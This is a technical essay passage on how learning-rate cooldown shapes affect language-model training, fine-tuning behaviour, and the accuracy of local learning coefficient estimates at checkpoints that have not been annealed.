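In the one-weight quadratic model, suppose the reference sits at the minimum and each run ends at a common offset $b$ plus its own random displacement of variance $V$. The mean loss of the nine runs is then $\tfrac12h(b^2+V)$, and averaging their weights gives a loss of $\tfrac12h(b^2+V/9)$. So the variance term captures eight ninths of the excess loss from jitter, and the bias includes the remaining ninth. The bias also includes older noise, because all nine runs inherit the displacement of their starting checkpoint and averaging cannot remove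 what they share. Along flat directions, 6,600 steps are too few for this displacement to decay. A high bias can therefore mean unfinished learning, inherited noise that has not yet decayed, or both.

The shape of the cooldown affects the tradeoff between bias and variance because the two depend on different parts of the schedule. The distance the weights travel depends on the sum of the learning rates over the whole cooldown, and the remaining jitter depends mostly on the rate near the end. The table gives both, calculated from the published formulas for a cooldown of 6,600 steps with $x$ running from 0 to 1.

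| Shape | Learning rate, as a share of the full rate | Travel, in steps at the full rate | Rate with a tenth of the cooldown left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | $1-x^2$ | 4,400 | 19% |
| Mirror cosine | $2(1-x)-\tfrac12(1+\cos\pi x)$ | 3,300 | 18% |
| Linear | $1-x$ | 3,300 | 10% |
| Cosine | $\tfrac12(1+\cos\pi x)$ | 3,300 | 2% |
| Lowered linear | $0.7\,(1-x)$ | 2,310 | 7% |
| Square root | $1-\sqrt x$ | 2,200 | 5% |

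Dremov and colleagues found high variance and low bias for the square and mirror-cosine shapes, which keep the rate high until late. The "lowered linear" family immediately drops the rate to a fraction of its stable value, then lowers it linearly to zero. A smaller fraction gave less variance and more bias. The sum of variance and bias was smallest for the square root and for lowered linear at 70 per cent. These two gave similar results, with slightly better perplexity for lowered linear. They concluded that there is nothing special about the square root. This is consistent with the table, where the two shapes have nearly the same travel and late rate.

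The pattern held for a model of 60 million parameters, for a second dataset, and when bias and variance were measured as distances between weights, without using the loss. The averaged models' loss varied with the shape, but it should have stayed about the same if cooldown only removed noise. Old noise along flat directions could account for part of the difference.

Two further measurements are consistent with the picture of weights bouncing between walls. Dremov and colleagues found that the direction of ten optimizer steps was almost at right angles to the direction from the pre-cooldown checkpoint to the finished model, so most of each local movement was sideways. They also measured the angle between each new gradient and AdamW's momentum, a running average of past gradients. At the start of the cooldown the alignment was negative, so each new gradient tended to undo recent movement, as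 expected if the weights keep overshooting. By the end it was slightly positive.

The quality of the annealed model also depends on optimizer settings. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how far back these averages reach. Averaging the squared gradient over more steps, by raising $\beta_2$, gave better results. When Dremov and colleagues lengthened both averages, the worst cooldown shape did almost as well as the best shape had done with the usual settings. A larger batch during cooldown helped if they kept the averages at the same number of steps, but hurt if they shortened them to cover the same number of tokens. So the same checkpoint can produce annealed models of different quality even when the length and data of the cooldown are fixed.

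### The batches a model saw last

Dremov and colleagues then ran the finished models over their own training data, in the original order, and computed the perplexity on every batch. The pre-cooldown model did clearly better on batches it had seen recently, but this advantage ended abruptly at the 80 per cent mark, where its training stopped. The annealed models showed a U-shaped pattern, with the lowest perplexity on batches some way before the end and higher perplexity on the very last ones. The learning rate is close to zero in the final steps, so the final batches have almost no effect on the model.

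The quadratic model gives the same shape for SGD. In a straight-line cooldown of $D$ steps that starts at rate $\eta$, a batch seen $u$ steps before the end moves the weight in proportion to the rate at that moment, $\eta u/D$. The steps that follow shrink this mark by a factor of about $e^{-\eta h u^2/(2D)}$. The product is largest at

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{D}{\eta h}}$$

With $D=6{,}600$ and $\eta=0.01$, the batches that have the largest effect along a stiff direction ($h=10$) come about 260 steps before the end of the cooldown, and for $h=0.1$ they come about 2,600 steps before the end. Along a direction with $h=0.01$, the memory is longer than the whole cooldown, so the batches at the start of the cooldown have the largest effect.

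Testing a raw checkpoint on recent training data is likely to overstate how much of the improvement will last. If a team adds a new source of text, saves a checkpoint a thousand steps later and measures its loss on that text, some of the improvement is memory of particular batches, which further training will erase. In the quadratic model, a linear cooldown of 6,600 steps on other data removes about 96 per cent of this memory where $\eta h=0.001$, but only about 28 per cent where $\eta h=0.0001$. The size of the overstatement therefore depends on where in the weights the memory is stored.

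Text held out from training avoids the problem. If the training data are well shuffled, the batches scheduled just after the checkpoint work equally well, because they come from the same mixture and the model has not seen them. The gap between the loss on the last few hundred batches and the loss on the next few hundred then directly measures the recency effect. If the mixture changes during training, this comparison fails because the two sets of batches also differ in content.

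Comparing a raw checkpoint with its annealed version raises another problem, because only the annealed model has trained on the cooldown batches. Dremov and colleagues defined the "shift" as the average change in perplexity over those batches, and the "deviation" as how unevenly perplexity changes across all the training data. The two quantities closely tracked bias and variance across cooldown shapes, but only when the team computed the shift on the cooldown batches alone. They say they have no firm justification for this choice, but suspect that the raw model's recency effect distorts the shift on older data.

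### Four short cooldowns against one long run

Some developers, including the teams behind OLMo 2 and Llama 3, run several cooldowns from one checkpoint and average the resulting models. Dremov and colleagues compared this with training for longer. They ran four cooldowns from the 26,400-step checkpoint, each on a different portion of data, and averaged the four models. They also used the same compute and data to train a single run of 52,800 steps, with a square-root cooldown over the last fifth.

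Every average beat the single cooldowns that went into it but lost to the long run. High-variance shapes such as the mirror cosine gave the best averages, as the decomposition predicts, because averaging removes much of the variance and so favors shapes with low bias. The noise reading explains why the averages beat their members, and the distance each run travels helps explain why they lost to the long run. The long run moves the equivalent of about 45,800 full-rate steps, while each of the four short runs moves 28,600 to 30,800, depending on the shape. Together, the short runs use four times as much data as one of them, but running them side by side moves none of them further along the valley. Dremov and colleagues suggest that their model was still underfitting, and that averages might close the gap in longer training.

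They also tested two changes to the procedure that matter to outsiders who want to anneal a public checkpoint. Many checkpoints are released without the optimizer's internal state, so a cooldown has to start with AdamW's running averages at zero. With the square-root shape, this reset made the result slightly worse. Switching off weight decay, the small pull towards zero that AdamW applies to every weight, was similarly harmful with that shape but could help with the high-variance shapes. The likely reason it can help is that normalization layers cancel the overall scale of many weight matrices. Without weight decay these matrices grow, so a step of the same size turns them through a smaller angle, which works like an extra reduction of the learning rate.

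### Does cooldown keep the ranking of runs?

If cooldown removed the same amount of noise from every run, the best raw checkpoint would also give the best annealed model. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) tests this for runs that differ only in warmup length. It branches each run into a 5,000-step linear decay and compares their validation-loss rankings before and after. The rankings mostly stayed the same. Where they changed, at intermediate branching points and higher peak learning rates, decay favoured the longer warmup.

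This supports comparing raw checkpoints, but only under the conditions of the test, which ranked runs separately at each peak learning rate. Runs with different learning rates have different amounts of jitter, so a cooldown can reverse their ranking, as in the sloping valley of the previous section.

Lowering the learning rate can also increase the loss, as happened with Marin's 8-billion-parameter model. *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon*, a log of one of its cooldowns, describes lowering the rate from 0.00017 to a tenth of that. The loss fell for most of the run, then began to rise when the learning rate reached about 0.000022. Lowering the rate further made the rise stronger on both training and held-out data. In the next attempt, recorded in *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill*, the team lowered the rate only to 0.00003.

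If the loss surface is a simple bowl, removing noise from a model cannot raise its loss, so the rise must have another cause. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* attributes it to logits exploding deep in the cooldown. Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop their overall level from drifting. To prevent this, Marin added z-loss, a small penalty that keeps that level near zero. A researcher who anneals a checkpoint should therefore watch the loss until the end of the cooldown instead of assuming that the last step is the best.

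### Equal loss, different models

Two finished models can have almost the same loss and still respond differently to further training. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model scored well as a base model but followed instructions badly after fine-tuning with a recipe that had worked on OLMo and Llama 3. The team suspected the learning rate schedule, because the model had trained with WSD and had much larger weights than OLMo and Llama 3.

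To test the suspicion, Marin trained the three 1.4-billion-parameter models mentioned in the first section. One ran at a high rate of 0.001 on a schedule that the team describes as linear in the write-up's setup and as WSD in its results. The other two followed cosine schedules with peaks of 0.001 and 0.0003. The final weights were larger when the learning rate, summed over the run, was higher. The team then fine-tuned each model four times with the same recipe and scored the answers on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares them with a reference system's.

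| Pretraining schedule | Average AlpacaEval score | Standard deviation over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| WSD, rate 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Cosine, peak 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Cosine, peak 0.0003 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

All of these scores are very low, and one of the four WSD runs beat its high-rate cosine counterpart, so the middle row is only weak evidence. The gap between the WSD model and the low-rate cosine model is clearer. Marin's explanation is that large weights need large updates to change a model's behaviour, and that normalization layers hide this during pretraining. Raising the learning rate in fine-tuning had already fixed many of the 8-billion-parameter model's problems. If this explanation is right, the WSD model had lost nothing and needed a different fine-tuning recipe.

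Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. After fine-tuning, they measured each model's loss on the fine-tuning data and on the original pretraining data, the second of which shows how much the model has forgotten. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining gave a better trade-off between the two losses, even where they made the base model's loss before fine-tuning worse.

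Shorter cooldowns helped too. For a 60-million-parameter model with a WSD schedule, a cooldown of 20 per cent of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but one of 5 per cent, the shortest they tried, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning on code. Their cooldowns ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate. In a workshop version, Watts and colleagues compared the schedules directly and found that WSD beat cosine after fine-tuning. WSD also held up better when the weights were rounded to four bits or disturbed with random noise.

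Marin's result conflicts with that of Watts and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two groups measured different things. Marin used one fine-tuning recipe and measured how well the model learned to follow instructions. Watts and colleagues searched over fine-tuning learning rates, which would compensate for large weights, and measured how much the model forgot for a given amount of learning. A WSD model can do badly on Marin's measure and well on theirs. The two groups also worked at different scales, and neither has repeated the other's test.

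Watts and colleagues attribute the forgetting to curvature, which rises as the learning rate falls. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. This estimate was usually higher than the observed losses, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. Higher peak learning rates did reduce the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights.

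Researchers also put OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model through a final stage of 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, once with AdamW and once with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers the weights towards flat regions of the loss. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model's benchmark average was slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it had lost 31 per cent less of its benchmark performance than the AdamW model, but SAM brought no improvement with music data.

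Rofin and colleagues saw the effect appear at the start of a real cooldown. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM3 for the same number of steps, then measured how much general ability each one lost and how far its internal activations rotated away from the base model's. The rotation stayed constant through the stable phase and rose sharply once the pretraining learning rate fell, and the loss of ability jumped at the same point. Tests on a SmolLM3 checkpoint saved before cooldown will therefore underestimate how much the finished model forgets in fine-tuning.

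### Facts and skills

None of this shows whether models pick up particular facts or skills mainly during cooldown. No published study seems to have tracked individual facts through a cooldown. Dremov and colleagues say it is still an open question which internal mechanisms change during this phase.

In the toy language of cities and names, near-certain names gained nothing from the decay, which is a reason to doubt that facts arrive late. Among studies of full language models, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. It inserts facts into the training data and tracks how quickly the model loses the resulting gain in probability as training continues. The model forgot facts more slowly at later checkpoints. But this advantage disappeared when training continued from each checkpoint at the same constant learning rate,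 so the slower forgetting came from the lower rate rather than the model's maturity. By the same logic, a fact seen early in a cooldown, while the rate is still fairly high, should be learned strongly and then retained. Whether the effect is large enough to matter for real text remains untested.

Skills do change during cooldown, but developers often change the data at the same time. According to its retrospective on the 8-billion-parameter run, Marin added higher-quality data during the first cooldown, after 3.78 trillion tokens. For its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin reports that the Mantis cooldown improved coding and mathematics "dramatically" compared with the earlier Bison cooldown, while general language benchmarks stayed competitive. Mantis ran for 32,000 steps and about 1.07 trillion tokens, and Marin lists two changes in it, a new way of shuffling the data and a better mix of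 mathematical text. Comparing the two finished models doesn't show how much each change contributed, or how much came from the falling learning rate. Separating the effects of the data and the learning rate would take four branches from one checkpoint, one for each combination of old or new data and constant or falling rate.

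## Estimating the local learning coefficient away from a minimum

Researchers who study how networks develop often measure the shape of the loss around each saved checkpoint, because it can reflect how complex the model has become. One such measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same output. The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss. Gradient noise keeps a stable-phase checkpoint above its minimum, and this excess loss directly causes an error in the usual LLC estimate.

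### Volume near a minimum

Take a minimum $w^*$ and a small neighbourhood around it. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\epsilon$. This volume shrinks as the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks, and the LLC measures how fast. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give the law as

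$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac1\epsilon\big)^{m-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases, which removes the logarithm.

With a single weight and the loss $w^2$, the weights with loss below a tolerance $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. This interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Cutting the tolerance tenfold leaves 32 per cent of the interval in the first case and 56 per cent in the second. The quartic minimum is flatter, so its interval shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to the LLC.

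The LLCs of independent directions add, so the loss $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a loss that is quadratic in all $d$ weights has an LLC of $d/2$. The LLC therefore behaves like half an effective number of parameters. It does not depend on steepness, because the interval where $aw^2$ is below $\epsilon$ has length $2\sqrt{\epsilon/a}$, and the exponent of $\epsilon$ is 1/2 for every positive $a$. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) also interprets the LLC as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small error is halved.

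### The estimator and its sampler

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. The standard estimator draws random weights near $w^*$ and records how much higher their loss is on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big)$$

The number $n$ is the size of the dataset, and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the draws favour low loss. The average runs over weights drawn with probability proportional to

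$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The second term, the localization, pulls the draws towards the checkpoint with strength $\gamma$. Without it, draws around a quadratic minimum have an average excess loss of $1/(2n\beta)$ per direction, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the correct 1/2. In a quartic direction the average is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4.

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the draws. It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

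$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size, $\nabla L_m$ is the gradient on a random batch of $m$ examples, and $\mathcal N(0,\varepsilon)$ is fresh random noise of variance $\varepsilon$ in every weight. The loss gradient pulls the weights downhill, the noise shakes them, and the localization holds them near the start. (Published versions differ by a factor of two in where they put $\gamma$, so its values are not always comparable.)

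The theory behind the estimator requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) restate the definition with that condition, along with Sumio Watanabe's theorem that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large $n$ if $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\log n$. They acknowledge that a Gaussian pull departs from the theorem, which assumes a bounded region. They also point out that SGLD has not been proven to sample correctly on the kind of loss surface that neural networks have, so the evidence that it works is empirical.

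### How displacement enters the estimate

The estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, although the theory uses the loss at the minimum. By definition, if the checkpoint's loss is $\Delta L$ above the minimum, the estimator subtracts $n\beta\,\Delta L$ too much. A short calculation shows how the localization changes this error, but it is a simple model and not a published result.

Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12hx^2$ and the checkpoint sits at $x=a$, so that $\Delta L=\tfrac12ha^2$. The sampler's draws then follow a bell curve with mean $sa$ and variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$, where

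$$s=\frac{\gamma}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

The fraction $s$ is close to 0 when the localization is weak compared with the curvature, and close to 1 when the localization pins the sampler to the checkpoint. The average loss of the draws is $\tfrac12h$ times the sum of the variance and $s^2a^2$. Subtracting $\Delta L$ and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

$$\hat\lambda=(1-s)\Big[\tfrac12-n\beta\,\Delta L\,(1+s)\Big]$$

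The 1/2 is the correct answer, and the rest of the bracket is the error from displacement. Since $1-s$ multiplies both, strong localization shrinks them in the same proportion and cannot turn a negative estimate positive. The estimate is negative whenever $n\beta\,\Delta L\,(1+s)$ exceeds 1/2. The excess loss needed for this falls from about $1/(2n\beta)$ with weak localization to about $1/(4n\beta)$ with very strong localization.

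Running a shorter chain does not help either. To leading order in the step size, the first SGLD step changes the expected loss by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(\operatorname{tr}H-n\beta\,\lVert\nabla L(w^*)\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}H$ is the sum of all curvatures at the checkpoint. Noise raises the loss in proportion to the curvature, and the gradient lowers it. For the quadratic direction the loss falls from the very first step if $n\beta\,\Delta L$ is above 1/2.

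The table shows the estimated LLC for 100 stiff directions with a total excess loss of 0.05, at two values of $n\beta$ and three of $s$. The correct LLC is 50. The smaller $n\beta$, 21.7, is $m/\log m$ for a batch of 100, and the larger, 72,382, is $n/\log n$ for a dataset of one million examples.

| $n\beta$ | $s$ | Correct part | Error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.7 | Near 0 | 50 | 1.1 | 48.9 |
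| 21.7 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.8 | 24.2 |
| 21.7 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 72,382 | Near 0 | 50 | 3,619 | −3,569 |
| 72,382 | 0.5 | 25 | 2,714 | −2,689 |
| 72,382 | 0.9 | 5 | 688 | −683 |

The same checkpoint gives an almost correct estimate at one setting and an absurd one at the other. When $s$ is near 0, the estimate crosses zero at $n\beta = 1{,}000$.

One can also read the condition as a comparison of temperatures. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that training at a constant learning rate with noisy batches often behaves approximately like Langevin sampling. A raw checkpoint is then a random draw. In the quadratic model of SGD, its average excess loss is $\eta\sigma^2/4$ per direction, while the LLC sampler's is $1/(2n\beta)$. The two are equal at $n\beta=2/(\eta\sigma^2)$, which is 200 for a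 learning rate of 0.01 and $\sigma^2=1$. At higher $n\beta$ the sampler is colder than training was, so it settles at a lower loss than the checkpoint and the estimate is negative. This threshold does not depend on the number of directions.

A small $n\beta$ keeps the error small, but the estimate then describes the loss surface at a coarse scale. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average difference in loss between the sampler's draws and the checkpoint, so an estimate of 50 at $n\beta=21.7$ means that the draws had a loss 2.3 higher on average. That is a large increase for a language model, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit of vanishingly small tolerances.

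Localization also makes the estimate depend on curvature, whereas the true LLC does not. With $n\beta=21.7$ and $\gamma=100$, a direction contributes half of what it should when its curvature is 4.6, and almost nothing when its curvature is far lower. The ten stiff directions ($h=10$) and ninety flat ones ($h=0.01$) from the worked example on jitter have a true LLC of 50 in total. The estimator would return 3.5 at an exact minimum, nearly all of it from the stiff directions, and 3.0 on a checkpoint that has settled at a learning rate of 0.01.

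Localization does help with directions in which the model is still learning. Along such a direction, with slope $g$ and negligible curvature, the sampler drifts $n\beta g/\gamma$ down the slope, and the estimate falls by $(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$. For $g=0.01$ and $\gamma=100$, the error is 0.0005 at $n\beta=21.7$ but about 5,200 at $n\beta=72{,}382$. A larger $\gamma$ reduces this error and leaves the signal from very stiff directions mostly intact, but it does not protect the estimate against jitter across a steep valley.

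### A language model at a constant rate

The best-known LLC curves for language models come from weights trained without lowering the learning rate. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers and 3.4 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens. They used AdamW for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and based most of the analysis on every tenth checkpoint.

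For each checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps, with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 100 text sequences. They set $n\beta=m/\log m$ with $m=100$, which gives 21.7. Their text gives the localization strength as 100, but a table of settings lists 200. They drew the batches from about a million lines of text that the model had not trained on, so the model's memory of recent batches could not affect the result. The usual choice of $\beta=1/\log n$ would have made $n\beta$ about 72,000 for a million lines. They avoided it for numerical reasons, because it would have required tiny sampling steps. Their choice also makes the displacement error in the quadratic model over 3,000 times smaller than the usual choice would.

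To find the stages of training, they smoothed the LLC curve and marked the points where its slope against the logarithm of time was zero. This gave five stages:

- **Steps 0 to 900.** The model learns bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow which.
- **Steps 900 to 6,500.** It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and begins to use information about position.
- **Steps 6,500 to 8,500.** Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, start attending to the previous token. The estimated LLC falls.
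- **Steps 8,500 to 17,000.** Induction heads form. These find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.
- **Steps 17,000 to 50,000.** Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

If the excess loss stayed steady, displacement from the minimum would barely move these boundaries, because a constant error lowers the whole curve without moving the points where its slope is zero. We can be less sure that the excess loss was steady in the first stage, when the weights had not had time to settle at the learning rate.

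The fall in the third stage needs checking, because a rise in excess loss would also lower the estimate. At $n\beta=21.7$, lowering the estimate by 1 in this way takes at least 0.046 of extra loss. A fall of 10 would take at least 0.46, which would be easy to see in the test loss unless the loss at the bottom of the valley fell at the same time. Small changes in the estimate, however, could come from changes in excess loss that are too small to notice. In a one-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar fall between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in the loss, but did not investigate its cause closely.

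They call the estimates late in training too noisy to support conclusions about further stages. In the example with 100 stiff directions, the excess loss varies by about 14 per cent from one checkpoint to another, which moves the estimate by only 0.15 at $n\beta=21.7$. Variation that small would not make a curve look noisy, so the sampler is a likelier source of the noise. As a precaution, they reset the random seed at each checkpoint so that every estimate used the same batches and injected noise. This smooths out differences caused by the sampler but leaves in those caused by the position of the weights.

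Five training runs with different initial weights and batch orders all showed the first four stages, and in three of them the last stage split further. This agreement shows that the stage boundaries do not depend on a particular initialization or batch order. However, all five runs used the same learning rate, so they would share any error it causes.

### A regression model with a changing rate

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a much smaller transformer, of about 52,000 parameters, to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They used a one-cycle schedule, so the learning rate was never constant. It rose linearly to 0.003 halfway through the 500,000 steps, then fell linearly. The table compares the stages they found with this schedule. The learning-rate column is calculated by assuming the rate starts and ends near zero.

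| Stage | Steps | Learning rate, as a share of the peak | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | Near its starting value | Learns to predict without the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | Rises to 16% | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | 16% to 50% | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | 50% to 100%, then down to 72% | Same trend, and more weights shrink to zero |
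| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | 72% to near zero | No significant change found |

The estimated LLC rose in LR2 and fell markedly over LR3 and LR4. A rising learning rate increases the excess loss and lowers the estimate, so part of that fall could come from displacement. The sampler settings give an $n\beta$ of about 67, so displacement must add at least 0.015 to the loss for each unit it takes off the estimate. The noise in the regression targets, which the model cannot predict, has a variance of 0.125, so displacement could cause a large fall only if the excess loss were comparable to that noise.

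If displacement had caused most of the fall, the estimate should have turned upwards soon after the peak at step 250,000. The method marks turning points as boundaries, and the nearest boundary came 70,000 steps later. This is evidence against displacement as the main cause, but it is not decisive, because the excess loss can lag behind the learning rate in directions that settle slowly. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that part of the decrease has a different cause. During LR3 and LR4, many of the weights in the final normalization layer shrank to zero, which leaves the output insensitive to other weights and should lower the true LLC.

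The weights may have shrunk because training had gone on long enough or because the learning rate had become high, and these explanations can't be distinguished from this run alone. Five seeds gave nearly identical stages, but they all followed the same schedule, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Repeating the run at a constant learning rate would show this. Comparing an LR4 checkpoint with the last one is also a problem because only the last is annealed.

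The run does show that the LLC estimate is more than a stand-in for curvature. Hoogland and colleagues also measured the largest curvature and the sum of all curvatures. Both began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC estimate was still rising, and began to rise again around step 120,000, while the estimate was falling. The two curvature measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

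### Negative estimates and tests at exact minima

The LLC cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means that the estimation has failed. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports negative estimates in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them. During training, the loss passes through a series of plateaus, and at each plateau the weight vectors form a regular polygon.

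Many estimates on the high-loss plateaus were negative. Chen and colleagues looked at the loss along individual SGLD chains and found that some had left the starting state for one with lower loss. They attribute this to the step size, which they kept the same for all checkpoints because they could not know in advance which state training would visit. The estimates still ranked the states correctly.

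For a more careful comparison they ran ten chains from each known state and chose the step size by hand. They discarded every chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. For the states with known theoretical values, the results were:

| State | Loss | Theoretical LLC | Estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
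| Pentagon, with one positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The estimates are close, but each is about one standard deviation too high. The discarding rule may contribute to this, since it removes chains for reaching low losses.

Displacement produces negative estimates even when the sampler stays in the valley, because the checkpoint already sits partway up its side. A smaller step size can prevent an escape, as Chen and colleagues report, but it only slows the sampler's descent to the bottom of the valley. Plots of the loss along each chain should help distinguish the two causes. An escape should appear as a sudden drop after a stretch of normal sampling, while displacement should make the loss fall steadily from the first step.

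Whether the discarding rule would keep chains started from a displaced checkpoint depends on the temperature. In the example with 100 stiff directions and weak localization, the sampler's average loss at $n\beta=72{,}382$ is 0.0007 above the minimum, while the checkpoint's loss is 0.05 above it. Almost every sample would have a lower loss than the checkpoint, so the rule would discard every chain. At $n\beta=21.7$ it would keep every chain, along with the small error they share.

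Large-scale tests of the estimator's accuracy have rarely examined checkpoints displaced from a minimum. Lau and colleagues introduced the estimator in 2023 and tested it both at constructed minima and at weights found by training. Hoogland and colleagues report that it recovered the true coefficient in both cases. Furman and Lau note that the test against known values covered only toy models with two parameters.

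Furman and Lau extended the tests to deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. These are the largest models for which the theoretical LLC is known. They built hundreds of such networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and their LLC estimates at an exact minimum agreed closely with theory. They also trained some networks for 50,000 steps of SGD at a constant learning rate of 0.01, and the estimates remained accurate at the end points.

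That second test does not supply the missing evidence for unannealed weights, because it avoids the difficulty. Furman and Lau generated the target outputs from a network of the same kind and added no noise, so a perfect network has zero error on every example. Gradient noise therefore vanishes at the minimum, and SGD can settle there without lowering its learning rate. With language data, even the best model cannot predict every next token, so the gradient noise never vanishes. Cullen and colleagues work in a similarly favourable setting. They follow LLC estimates through grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing the training data to solving the task, and compare solutions whose training loss is already close to zero, which leaves little room for excess loss.

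Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark also uses exact minima of deep linear networks. They compared five samplers on models of up to about 100 million parameters and found that SGLD worked best when it rescaled each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This result helps in choosing a sampler but does not apply to a checkpoint above its minimum.

For estimates along a training run, Furman and Lau instead replaced the target outputs at each checkpoint with the checkpoint's own outputs. The checkpoint then fits its data perfectly, so it is a global minimum of the new loss. In the quadratic model, this moves the minimum to the checkpoint, and the estimate is $(1-s)/2$ with no error from displacement.

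The same method should in principle work for a language model. One would score the sampled weights by how far their predicted probabilities depart from the checkpoint's, without using the actual next tokens. The result would measure how many directions in weight space change the model's current behaviour, including any behaviour due to jitter, rather than the complexity of a good solution to the original task.

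### The reply that the estimator measures something else

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not match the theory. They note that chains started far from a minimum would be expected to explore directions in which the loss falls, but their estimates were stable throughout training when localization was strong enough. They suggest that the estimator may return the LLC of a different function, one that has a critical point (zero gradient) at the current weights, and they leave the question to future work.

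The relabelled loss of Furman and Lau is one function with that property. If the estimator measured the LLC of such a function, it would return $(1-s)/2$ in the quadratic model, but it returns that number minus $n\beta\,\Delta L\,(1-s^2)$. The two values are close when $n\beta\,\Delta L$ is small, as it probably was in the language model experiment, and the difference grows with $n\beta$. So the reply can explain why estimates at a high sampling temperature look sensible, but it doesn't justify using the same checkpoints at a low one.

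This conflicts with the usual tuning advice. Hoogland and colleagues recommend making $\beta$ as large as possible, up to $1/\log n$, and $\gamma$ as small as possible without letting chains escape. Both choices bring the estimate closer to its definition at a true minimum, but a larger $\beta$ magnifies the displacement error at a jittery checkpoint.

### Which comparisons hold

Within one run at a constant learning rate, differences between LLC estimates can be informative as long as the excess loss changes little. The batch size and optimizer must also stay the same, since both affect the jitter. The error then shifts every checkpoint's estimate by nearly the same amount, which preserves the shape of the curve but makes its absolute level unreliable. Two runs that differ only in their random seed are comparable for the same reason. A larger model has more directions in which to jitter,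 so its estimates may be shifted more.

LLC estimates from checkpoints saved at different learning rates are not comparable without a correction. In the example with ten stiff and ninety flat directions, lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the estimate from 3.0 to about 3.5 once the weights have settled, though the loss surface has not changed. Checkpoints from before and after the start of a cooldown have the same problem, and the change in curvature adds to it. With $n\beta=21.7$ and $\gamma=100$, a rise in a direction's curvature from 6 to 7, like the one Belloni and colleagues measured, increases the signal from that direction by about 7 per cent. The true LLC does not depend on curvature, so this increase is an artefact of localization.

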